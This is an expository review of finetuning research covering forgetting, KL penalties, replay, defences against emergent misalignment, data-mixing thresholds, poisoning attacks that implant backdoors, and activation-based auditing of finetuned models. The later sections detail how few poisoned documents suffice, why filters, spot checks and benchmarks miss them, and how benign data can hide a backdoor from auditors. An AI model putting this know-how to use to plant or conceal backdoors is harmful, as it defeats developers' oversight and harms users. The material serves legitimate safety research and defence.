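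The stiffness has to vary between weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the first task while learning the second. Equally stiff springs on all weights reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With the Fisher weighting, it learned the second task and retained the first. The researchers also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. Agents trained with the penalty learned several games, while those trained without it never learned more than one, so their total score stayed below 1.

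### What a KL penalty charges for

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such distribution is from another. If p is the original model's distribution and q the finetuned model's,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_t p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero when the two agree, and large when the finetuned model gives little probability to tokens that the original favoured. Some methods swap p and q. A KL penalty adds λ times this quantity to the loss on the target data.

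Suppose the prompt is "4 + 2 =". The table gives invented probabilities for the original model and for two finetuned versions.

| Model | "6" | "8" | Anything else | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Slightly changed | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Answers swapped | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.45 |

The small change makes "8" nine times as likely but adds almost no penalty. The penalty for the swap is about seventy times as large. Because the formula contains only probabilities, the penalty is the same whether "8" is a mistake or the right answer in a new notation that the developer wants to teach. A shift from safe to harmful advice gets the same penalty as any other shift that moves the probabilities by the same amount.

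If "8" is the answer in the target data, the two terms of the loss conflict on the same prompt. Minimising their sum is equivalent to training on blended labels, with weight 1 on the new answer and weight λ on the original model's prediction. The loss is lowest when the probability of "8" is (1 + 0.01λ) / (1 + λ), which is 0.91 at λ = 0.1 and about 0.5 at λ = 1.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out that elastic weight consolidation can be seen as an approximate KL penalty on the old task. For small changes in the weights, the KL divergence on the old task's inputs is roughly half the sum of F_i times the squared change in each weight, ignoring interactions between weights. The blended-label conflict doesn't arise because the old task's inputs are not the ones whose answers have to change.

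### Defences against emergent misalignment

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties and mixing as defences against emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes may suggest self-harm when someone asks an everyday question. A company that sells finetuning wants to prevent this without stopping customers from teaching the model new things.

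The team finetuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. They then gave the model 24 general prompts and had a second language model grade the replies. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They used held-out questions from the training domain to check whether the model had still learned the narrow behaviour.

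Besides a KL penalty with λ = 0.1, computed on the target data, they tried four kinds of defence:

- LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the finetuned and original models' activations.
- Persona vectors are directions in the activations linked to a trait. Adding an "evil" one during training leaves the weights less reason to move that way.
- Inoculation prompting puts an instruction to be evil into the system prompt during training, and removes it afterwards.
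- Interleaving mixes in harmless instruction-and-answer pairs from a public dataset, WildGuardMix. Interleaving++ selects those pairs instead of drawing them at random.

Both interleaving methods in the table added about 270 examples to the target data, an increase of 5%. The figures are averages over the four datasets. The middle column shows the rate of harmful answers in the training domain as a percentage of the rate without a defence.

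| Method | Reduction in general misalignment | Narrow behaviour kept | Incoherent general replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 100% | 18% |
| KL penalty | 91% | 49% | 1% |
| LDIFS | 2% | 101% | 18% |
| Persona vectors | 97% | 53% | 4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42% | 93% | 14% |
| Interleaving, random | 87% | 99% | 18% |
| Interleaving++ | 94% | 102% | 13% |

The KL penalty and the persona vectors removed most of the general misalignment, but also about half of the narrow behaviour. Interleaving removed nearly as much general misalignment or more, and left the narrow behaviour intact. Interleaving is therefore the useful method for builders of test models, because it preserves the expression rate in the intended domain.

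Changing the strength of each method confirms the difference. On the medical data, a KL penalty with λ = 0.01 lowered general misalignment only from 19.8% to 15.4%. At λ = 0.3, general misalignment fell to zero, but harmful medical answers also fell from 52% to 7%. With Interleaving++, raising the added data from 1% to 50% cut general misalignment from 11.8% to 0.1%, while harmful medical answers stayed at about 51%. Adding 1% of selected chat removed at most half of the misalignment caused by the three advice datasets, whereas 1% of old text can preserve most of a model's ability to predict web pages.

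Each of these figures comes from a single training run. The grading rule can also understate misalignment when a method makes replies incoherent, because incoherent replies never count as misaligned. Random interleaving has this problem at higher doses. With 20% added data, a third of the general replies from the model trained on legal advice were incoherent, compared with 23% without a defence. Low misalignment on general prompts also does not rule out misalignment on special prompts.

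### Choosing the interleaved examples

To choose data for Interleaving++, Kaczér and colleagues first trained several models to be misaligned on domains other than the one they wanted to defend. They then measured how well each candidate answer fitted those models and the original aligned model. The score for an example d is

s(d) = ( L_mis(d) − L_aligned(d) ) / ( L_aligned(d) + ε ),

where L_aligned is the aligned model's average loss per token of the answer, L_mis is the same loss averaged over the misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops answers with an unusually low aligned loss from dominating the ranking. An answer with an aligned loss of 0.8 and a misaligned loss of 1.2 scores about 0.5. High-scoring answers are ones that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned model does not, so training on them works against a shift towards misalignment.

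Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, and training on them made replies to general questions less coherent, so the team dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words. The remaining data is still unrelated to insecure code or bad medical advice, but it is less neutral than a random sample of chat.

The advantage of selection was less clear in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With 5% added data, Interleaving++ beat random interleaving on medical advice and code but did slightly worse on legal and security advice. Selection without the refusal filter did clearly worse than random sampling on all three advice datasets. At 50%, Interleaving++ had a lower misalignment rate than random interleaving on all four datasets.

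### Why the penalty blocked some new learning

Kaczér and colleagues also built a harmless task that contradicts what the model knows. In its three harder versions, the arithmetic symbols swap meanings, so that "4 + 2" might mean four times two. Ordinary finetuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on these versions, and Interleaving++ reached 32% to 38%. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. It had no difficulty with the version that kept the usual meanings.

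On every one of these prompts, the target data trains the model to give an answer that the original model treats as wrong, and the penalty discourages that answer. Interleaved examples use other prompts and train the model to keep answering ordinary requests well, which is compatible with learning a new meaning for a plus sign.

The blended-label calculation doesn't fully explain such a complete failure, because at λ = 0.1 it still gives the new answer a probability of 0.91. The direction of the KL may matter, because if p and q are swapped, the penalty depends on how unlikely the new answer was under the original model. If that probability was one in a billion, the best compromise at λ = 0.1 gives the new answer a probability of just under one half, and a worked solution needs several such tokens in a row.

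Distance from the original model also isn't enough to predict failure. The same team finetuned the model to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Before finetuning, it got no exact matches. Ordinary finetuning reached 41.6%, and finetuning with the KL penalty reached 44.6%. The answers are copied from the text, so the original model may already have given many of the right tokens a reasonable probability. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would hinder real customers.

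### Computing the penalty on other text

A KL penalty on the target data can also fail to protect old abilities, because it covers only the text it is computed on. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) reports results for four chat models trained on invented news stories and on biomedical documents. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned the news, its score on hard maths problems fell from 50% to 24%, and with a KL penalty it still fell to 28%. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the penalty prevented nearly all of the fall in maths after the news training, but none of it after the biomedical training. The models lost the most in abilities they had gained after pretraining, such as following instructions and solving maths problems.

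Padmanabhan and colleagues avoid the conflict between penalty and target by changing what the model has to match. The original model predicts the next sentence of a document from the first part, and the model in training has to match that prediction without being given the first part. Minimising the KL divergence then trains the model on the new facts instead of penalising it for learning them. Among versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had lost no more than about five points on each of three general tests, this method scored 44% on questions about the news, compared with 36% for ordinary finetuning.

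Another solution is to compute the KL penalty on replay data, as Marek and colleagues did. In their Verilog experiment, next-token training on a substitute corpus made forgetting worse, but a KL penalty on the same corpus almost eliminated forgetting. The penalty only trains the model to keep its earlier predictions on that text, whether good or bad, so the source of the text matters much less.

A model can retain whole skills by training on replay text it generated itself. In a small demonstration, Marek and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. The model kept all its earlier skills when the training data included these examples, and lost those skills completely without them.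 On text that a model has generated itself, next-token training and the KL penalty have the same gradient on average. The next-token gradient is noisier because it treats each generated token as the only right answer, whereas the KL penalty uses the model's full set of probabilities.

### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues asked whether the amount of drift predicts the amount of forgetting. They compared supervised finetuning, which trains on answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, which makes the model's own successful answers more likely. On maths, science and tool-use tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of other abilities, while supervised finetuning made similar gains but eroded old abilities.

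To find out why, they built a toy task in which a small network labels images of digits. Any even digit counts as a correct label for an even number, so many different sets of answers are equally good. Forgetting of an earlier clothing-recognition task followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence from the original network on the new task, whatever the training method. The fit had an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.58 for the Fisher-weighted change in weights and 0.55 or less for changes in activations. In the language models, the KL relation was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

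*RL's Razor* then trained the small network on supervised labels chosen to solve the task with the least KL divergence, and the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In the paper's account, reinforcement learning protects old abilities because it starts from answers the model already gives, and so finds a solution close by. The paper does not explain why drift on the new task should damage old abilities.

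Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) agree in *Retaining by Doing* that training on the model's own answers matters, but they found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold. Many reinforcement learning methods include a KL penalty, and removing it made little difference except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Supervised finetuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data.

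A measure that predicts forgetting may still make a poor penalty. The digit task has many solutions, so a penalty can favour the one nearest the original model without hurting performance on the task. The task with swapped arithmetic symbols has only one right answer, far from the original model's, so a penalty has no closer solution to favour.

### Learning rate and forgetting

Some of the forgetting attributed to supervised finetuning comes from the choice of learning rate and batch size. In one of the worst cases in *Retaining by Doing*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general-knowledge questions. With supervised finetuning, it gained 11 points on them and lost 38.5 on other tasks, while with reinforcement learning it gained 15 and lost nothing. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated this case with other learning rates and batch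 sizes, and found a setting where supervised finetuning matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new skill by about 1 percentage point and preserved 9 more points of old ability.

Other results are less favourable to low learning rates. Chen and colleagues found that a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting but never reached the same target score, even with ten passes instead of two. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) also reports that lowering the rate alone left the new skill uncompetitive. It derives a bound on the forgetting caused by each training step, which is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss on the current batch. The risk of forgetting is greatest at the start, when the loss is high,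 so the proposed schedule takes smaller steps on high-loss batches and larger ones later.

A low learning rate also makes finetuning take longer. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English until they all reached the same loss, then finetuned them on Spanish to a fixed loss. Lowering the finetuning rate reduced forgetting up to a point, after which halving the rate doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further.

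Replay, which put English and Spanish sequences in the same batches, removed most of this trade-off. The models could train at a high learning rate, reach the Spanish target much sooner and still keep their English. Without the English examples, the only way to protect the models' English is to keep the updates too small to do much harm.

Comparisons between mixed and unmixed training should tune the learning rate for both. Kaczér and colleagues used one rate for all their defences, so their results do not show how much emergent misalignment a lower rate would have produced without any defence.

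### What each method leaves free

Elastic weight consolidation restricts changes to the weights themselves, so it applies to every input, but it protects only what the Fisher values captured. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, is a cruder restriction of the same kind. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that it often reduced both forgetting and learning. In a 205-million-parameter model, however, Marek and colleagues found that it learned less and forgot more than full finetuning, so limiting how the weights can change does not guarantee that the outputs stay the same.

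A KL penalty restricts the model's outputs on the text where it is computed. If that text is the target data, the penalty works against the behaviour that the developer of a test model wants to implant. Using replayed or self-generated text avoids this conflict, unless the behaviour also appears there. Mixed-in examples restrict the model even less, because they reward good predictions on a sample of unrelated inputs. The model's behaviour on other inputs depends on how it generalises from both the mixed-in and the target data. Neither method directly limits changes in activations, so a model can keep its ordinary outputs and still carry internal traces of its finetuning.

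## Whether the share or the number of examples decides what is learned

Kaczér and colleagues found that the model still learned its narrow behaviour when they added half as much harmless chat as there was target data. Larger amounts of unrelated data could prevent the model from learning the target data, but published results differ on when this happens. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that small models learned almost nothing from their target data when its share of the mixture was below a critical level, even after thousands of passes over it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents had much the same effect whether the rest of the training text came to 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. Both papers mainly studied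 pretraining, with smaller experiments on already pretrained models.

### A critical share of biographies

Gu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, each with a randomly drawn birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so one person's details don't help predict another's. Each time a biography appeared in training, its sentences had a new order and new wording. To test a model, the team gave it the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthplace is", and accepted only an exact match, which guessing achieves 0.4% of the time.

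They pretrained models on a mix of the biographies and FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages. The table shows how a model with 70 million parameters did after training on 32 billion tokens, with biographies of 320,000 people in the mix. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Share of biographies in the mixture | Accuracy on the biographies |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
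| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

A model with 410 million parameters, trained to recall facts on 1.28 million people, still had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share but reached about 80% accuracy at a 40% share. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar jump, though in short runs with 20,000 people or fewer.

The share and the number of examples fall together in the table, but Gu and colleagues also varied the share while keeping the number of examples fixed. They trained the 70-million-parameter model on 64 billion tokens with a 20% share of biographies, 32 billion with 40%, and 16 billion with 80%. Each biography appeared several hundred times in every run. The models' accuracies were 0.5%, 40% and 87%, respectively.

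The team also extended the 20% run to 512 billion tokens, but accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times. The 410-million-parameter model gained nothing from about 200 exposures at the same share.

Halving the share of biographies from 80% to 40% roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as would be expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below a 40% share, the training needed rose much faster. At a 25% share, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

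### Capacity as a knapsack

The small model had enough capacity to store most of the biographies, since it learned 87% of them when they made up most of the mixture. At a 20% share, it used that capacity for web text instead. Gu and colleagues compare a fully trained model to a person packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, and the training loss is lowest when each unit of capacity stores whatever reduces the loss most.

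A small example with invented numbers shows why this produces a threshold. The first unit of capacity used for web text captures the most useful patterns, and each further unit helps less. Every unit used for biographies helps equally, because the facts are unrelated and equally common. The last two columns show each gain multiplied by that data's share of the mixture.

| Where one unit of capacity goes | Fall in loss on that kind of text | Fall in mixture loss, 20% biographies | Fall in mixture loss, 40% biographies |
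|---|---|---|---|
| First unit on web text | 40 | 32 | 24 |
| Second unit on web text | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Third unit on web text | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Fourth unit on web text | 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Fifth unit on web text | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Sixth unit on web text | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Any unit on biographies | 10 | 2 | 4 |

When biographies make up 20% of the training data, a model with four units gains 3.2 from using its fourth unit on web text and only 2 from using it on biographies, so it learns no biographies. At 40%, it gains more from using that unit on biographies. The two gains are equal when 10r = 4(1 − r), where r is the share of biographies, so the switch happens at just under 29%. A model with six units learns some biographies even at 20%, because its extra units would gain little from web text.

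Longer training does not change any number in the table, since the model sees more of both kinds of text in the same proportion. Removing some of the people while keeping the 20% share does change the numbers, because each remaining person comes up more often. With half as many people, each comes up twice as often, so a unit used on them is worth 4 instead of 2, and the four-unit model starts to learn them.

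Gu and colleagues varied the number of people in the data for the 410-million-parameter model while keeping the share at 20%. Accuracy was 0.4% with all 1.28 million people and 1.2% with 800,000, then jumped to 39.8% with 720,000. With 320,000 it was 23.5%. Judging by these results, the test probably still covered all 1.28 million people, which would make the maximum for 320,000 about 25%.

Biographies made up 20% of the mixture in both runs. When the data held 640,000 people, each appeared about 100 times and accuracy was 37.5%. When it held all 1.28 million and training lasted four times as long, each appeared about 200 times, but the model learned almost none of them. In these runs, the outcome depended on each fact's share of all the training text, not on the total share of biographies or the number of exposures.

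The effect also appeared in models that had already been through most of pretraining, a setting closer to finetuning. The team trained such a model on real Wikipedia biographies at a 10% share, and dropping half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts it learned. Restating key facts in a very compact form, with the total share unchanged, raised the number up to twentyfold, because shorter statements let each fact appear more often.

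The knapsack argument also predicts how the threshold moves with model size. If loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A·M^(−α), one more unit of capacity lowers it by about α·A·M^(−α−1). When the facts are a small part of the mixture, a fact is worth storing once its frequency f outweighs that gain, so

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

To check this, Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 biographies very unequal frequencies within a total share of 1%, and recorded the frequency at which each model's accuracy first dropped below 80%. That frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The loss curve on FineWeb-Edu gave an α of about 0.283, which predicts a power of 1.283. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer, compared with 19 times for the predicted exponent.

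The theory describes an ideal learner that has trained long enough to reach the best allocation, which real runs only approximate. Other work supports its general form. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also relates factual recall to model size and topic frequency together. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge crowds out random facts, leaving them orders of magnitude less capacity than the parameter count suggests.

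### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues studied data poisoning, in which somebody slips examples into a model's training data to implant a behaviour. They implanted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue. In the main experiment, the cue made the model produce gibberish.

The experiment used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Models of the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on twice that amount. Each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount was tested with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. Each of the resulting 24 setups was run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

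The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise above 50 meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also developed at a similar pace in all the models relative to the number of poisoned documents they had seen.

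A second pretraining experiment tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German. The team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, though the model needed more of them when they were packed densely into the same batches, perhaps because fewer separate updates then included them.

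In the finetuning version, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the cue was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Their fitted formula has the required number growing with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so this hundredfold increase adds only three or four poisoned examples. They caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

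The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant under dilution, but it depends on other settings. When the team finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, a success rate above 80% required between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. With the dataset size fixed, that number ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, and lower rates required more examples.

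Continued training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the language switch faded over at least 1,700 further steps, and the speed varied with how the poisoned examples had been distributed. A short round of finetuning that imitated safety training then removed almost all of it. The published counts are therefore the numbers of poisoned examples needed to implant a behaviour, and more may be needed for it to last through later training.

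### Many facts or one association

The two results may be compatible because the models had very different things to learn, though neither team tested this explanation. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million unrelated facts, each helping the model predict a few tokens about one person. The kind of backdoor Souly and colleagues used is a single association that helps the model predict tokens in every poisoned document.

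In the knapsack example, suppose that storing the association takes a ten-thousandth of a unit of capacity and lowers the loss on poisoned documents by 10, or 100,000 per unit. Even if poisoned documents make up only 0.01% of the mixture, storing the association lowers the loss on the whole mixture by 10 per unit, compared with about 4 for the fourth unit of web text. A model would learn the association long before it learned any biographies.

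Part of the conflict also comes from the choice of training lengths. In Souly and colleagues' main series, the amount of text grows in proportion to model size M, so the share of a fixed number of documents shrinks as 1/M. Gu and colleagues' threshold shrinks slightly faster, as 1/M^1.15 or 1/M^1.28. If the same law applied to backdoors, the number of documents needed would fall by 37% to 58% between the 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models. A roughly constant count across model sizes is therefore close to what a frequency threshold predicts.

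That calculation cannot explain the runs in which Souly and colleagues changed the amount of clean data and kept the model the same. If there is a frequency threshold, enough clean data would eventually push the poisoned documents below it. They must have been well above it in these runs, as one would expect for an association that takes little capacity to learn. In finetuning, the clean examples may also not have had time to displace the backdoor, since a single pass through the data is far from the fully settled training that the knapsack argument assumes.

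One of Gu and colleagues' experiments fits this account. They trained models on a mixture that included a collection of mathematical web pages, with examples of a simple rule, finding the largest of 30 numbers, placed among them. A 70-million-parameter model scored 60% on new lists after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples, when the collection made up half of the mixture and the examples about 0.01% of it. A model of the same size had learned almost nothing from biographies that made up 25% of its mixture. Models also failed to learn the rule when the collection's share was too low, but this threshold was at a much lower frequency than the one for biographies.

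Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, come closest to testing the idea directly. In their simplest setting, a small network learns 32 regression tasks that appear at different frequencies. Each task depends on a set of features, and the network has room for only N features in total. They prove that the best solution keeps the N features with the highest utility:

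utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature to that task.

Suppose one task makes up 1% of the examples and depends on a single feature that contributes 1. Another task makes up 10% but depends on 100 features that contribute 0.01 each. Multiplying frequency by contribution gives the single feature a utility of 0.01 and each of the hundred a utility of 0.001. A network that lacks the capacity to learn both tasks therefore learns the rarer one.

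Huang and colleagues also found a reason why dilution hurts small models in particular. A small network learns a little from each example of a rare task, but updates from the common tasks overwrite this before the next example arrives. A wide network keeps more of each update and can build on it. In one test, the researchers withheld the rare task for some steps and then presented all the missed examples at once, which kept both count and share the same. Longer gaps damaged learning at every size, but far more in narrow networks.

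They then pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on web text and inserted two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the updates from ordinary text were almost perpendicular to the direction needed for the comparison task, while in a model with 20 million they often conflicted with it. Model size may therefore explain some of the difference between the two original studies, since even the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained was larger than the two that Gu and colleagues used for most of their work.

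However, Huang and colleagues varied complexity only in the simple regression setting, because they found it hard to define for natural tasks. Testing the explanation would require varying the complexity of an implanted behaviour in a language model while keeping the number and share of its examples fixed, and none of these studies does that.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) suggests another reason why tiny shares can be enough. It gives a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, after an attacker has shifted a fraction π of one class and relabelled it. If the neuron can only use the features it started with, the shift needed for a successful backdoor scales as π^(−1/2). If it can adapt a feature to the data, the shift needed scales as only π^(−1/4). When the poisoned share is a hundred times smaller, the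 shift must therefore be ten times as large with fixed features, but only about three times as large with an adapted one. Experiments on image datasets showed the same advantage for networks that learn features. However, the shift needed in the model still depends on the share, and the model has no equivalent of a growing text corpus, so it is at most consistent with what Souly and colleagues found.

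*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a set of language models built for research on memorisation, provides evidence that share matters when the number of examples is fixed. The team inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into two pretraining corpora, of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and repeated each text up to 256 times. At the same number of repetitions, an 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly all of their tests. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, a smaller model had forgotten them by the end. These results fit the capacity account, because the inserted texts are a large collection of separate details. They also show that Souly and colleagues' result does not extend to everything a model can learn from a fixed number of documents.

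Behaviours more complex than gibberish also seem to need more examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one that had to survive a full course of later training. Its success rate rose with model size at a fixed 0.1% share of poisoned data. In a single-seed test, the rate fell from 20% to about 1% when they cut the poisoned data 200-fold, to 2,500 documents, which is still ten times the number that was enough for gibberish. Their corpus always had 100 billion tokens, so count and share fell together and the test can't show which caused the drop.

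*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) varied the share and the number of bad examples separately, in 161 finetuning runs with another complex behaviour, and found that the number decided whether a model learned it. No model learned the behaviour from fewer than 750 bad examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. The benign examples affected where the behaviour appeared. Models trained on at least as many benign as bad examples mostly kept it to its intended context, while the others often showed it on ordinary prompts as well.

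### When someone controls only part of the data

A person who posts documents on the public web, or a contractor who supplies some of a company's finetuning examples, can decide how many examples to contribute but not how much other data the developer adds. For simple associations, the evidence suggests that using more data does not make developers safer, though it would if only the share mattered. Souly and colleagues note that a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to insert material, while the amount required stays about the same.

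The developer still controls much that affects the outcome, including the learning rate and how much clean training follows. Dilution also still helps to stop a model learning many separate details, and Wei and colleagues recommend it to limit the memorisation of private or copyrighted text. An outsider who wanted a model to learn many false claims would probably have to meet the frequency threshold for each claim, whereas one who wanted a single crude reaction might not.

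A defender therefore cannot assume that a low percentage of suspect data is safe. One millionth of a trillion-token corpus is a million tokens, or nearly 600 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. In a finetuning set of 100,000 examples, 0.1% is 100 examples, more than GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn the language switch. A filter that catches 99% of 25,000 poisoned documents still leaves 250.

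Spot checks are unlikely to help at these rates. The 13-billion-parameter model's corpus would contain about 155 million documents if they were all as long as the poisoned ones. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. Ordinary capability tests are also unlikely to reveal the poisoning. Souly and colleagues found little or no difference between the benchmark scores of a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model and those of the original, and Hu and colleagues saw no sign of the poisoning in tests on clean inputs.

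Adding clean data to a suspect set may even make the behaviour harder to detect. If the pattern that Pallakonda and colleagues found holds more widely, the model would still learn the behaviour, but the extra data would help confine it to its intended context, where an auditor without the right prompt is less likely to see it.

Defenders can't rely on a safe number of examples instead of a percentage either. In the experiments above, the number needed to teach a behaviour ranged from a few dozen to 750 or more, depending on the behaviour, the model and the learning rate. When the number of examples is close to the minimum needed, chance also affects how often the behaviour appears. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same amount of data. The models' final training losses were almost identical, but one model showed the behaviour in 23% of test cases and another in 99.7%.

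Builders of test models control the whole mixture, so they can avoid most of this uncertainty by keeping the number of target examples fixed as they add unrelated data. A simple behaviour should then survive heavy dilution, but a large set of invented facts is more likely to be lost as its share falls, especially in a small model. A builder who wants the model to retain such facts may do better to teach fewer of them and repeat each one more often.

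## How unrelated data weakens the traces that finetuning leaves in activations

A simple behaviour can survive heavy dilution if the number of target examples stays the same, but dilution might still make the finetuning harder to detect in the model's internals. In the main experiment on this, Minder and colleagues trained small chat models on 40,000 synthetic documents asserting a false fact, mixed with varying amounts of web text, up to two web texts per document. They then examined each version of the model with the same tools. These tools detect only some of the changes that finetuning makes, which limits what can be concluded from a weak reading.

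### Reading a difference on random text

Minder and colleagues call their method the Activation Difference Lens. They take 10,000 passages of general web text, chosen without regard to the finetuning topic, and run each one through the original and the finetuned model. In both models they record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions j, they subtract one from the other and average over all passages x:

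δ_j = average over x of [ h_finetuned,j(x) − h_original,j(x) ]

Averaging over random passages cancels changes in activations that differ from passage to passage and keeps those that finetuning made everywhere. If finetuning shifts a model's activations towards baking only when a text is about baking, the shift barely affects δ, because few random passages are about baking. A slight shift towards baking in every text still shows up in δ, because every passage contributes to it.

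The result is five long lists of numbers that a person can't understand by reading them, so Minder and colleagues used three existing techniques to interpret them.

The logit lens sends δ directly through the model's last step, which normally turns the final layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones δ points towards.

Patchscope uses the finetuned model itself to translate δ into tokens. The model gets a prompt that repeats a few items, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ and look at which tokens the model predicts next. Because the rest of the prompt is repetition, the model tends to predict tokens related to what the inserted activation represents. The items in the prompt can leak into the prediction, so the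 researchers used three different sets of items and kept only tokens that ranked high with all of them. They tried 30 scales for δ, and a language model picked the one that gave the largest coherent group of tokens. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

Steering exaggerates the effects of finetuning. While the finetuned model writes a reply, the researchers add a multiple of δ to its activations at every position. They search for the largest multiple at which at least eight of ten replies still make sense. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it answered with "a cozy cat coffee".

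To quantify these readings, the team had a language model judge how many of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the finetuning topic, and took the score from the best of the five positions. They also measured how close the steered replies were in meaning to the finetuning data. With Patchscope, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the type of finetuning and the model. Using the averaged activations of either model alone, rather than the difference between them, gave far fewer relevant tokens.

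The exact percentages depend on the judge model. GPT-5 Mini, which the team used, counted more tokens as relevant than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, and agreement among the three was only moderate. But all three found many more relevant tokens in the difference between the two models' activations than in either model's activations alone.

### What an automated auditor learned

The team tested 33 finetuned models, built on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a guessing game in which they hid a word, and one was the cat-lover model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the tokens and the steered replies, and could send a few prompts to the original and finetuned models. It then described what the finetuning was for, and a second language model graded the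 description from 1 to 5.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Broad objective named (grade 2 or higher) | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
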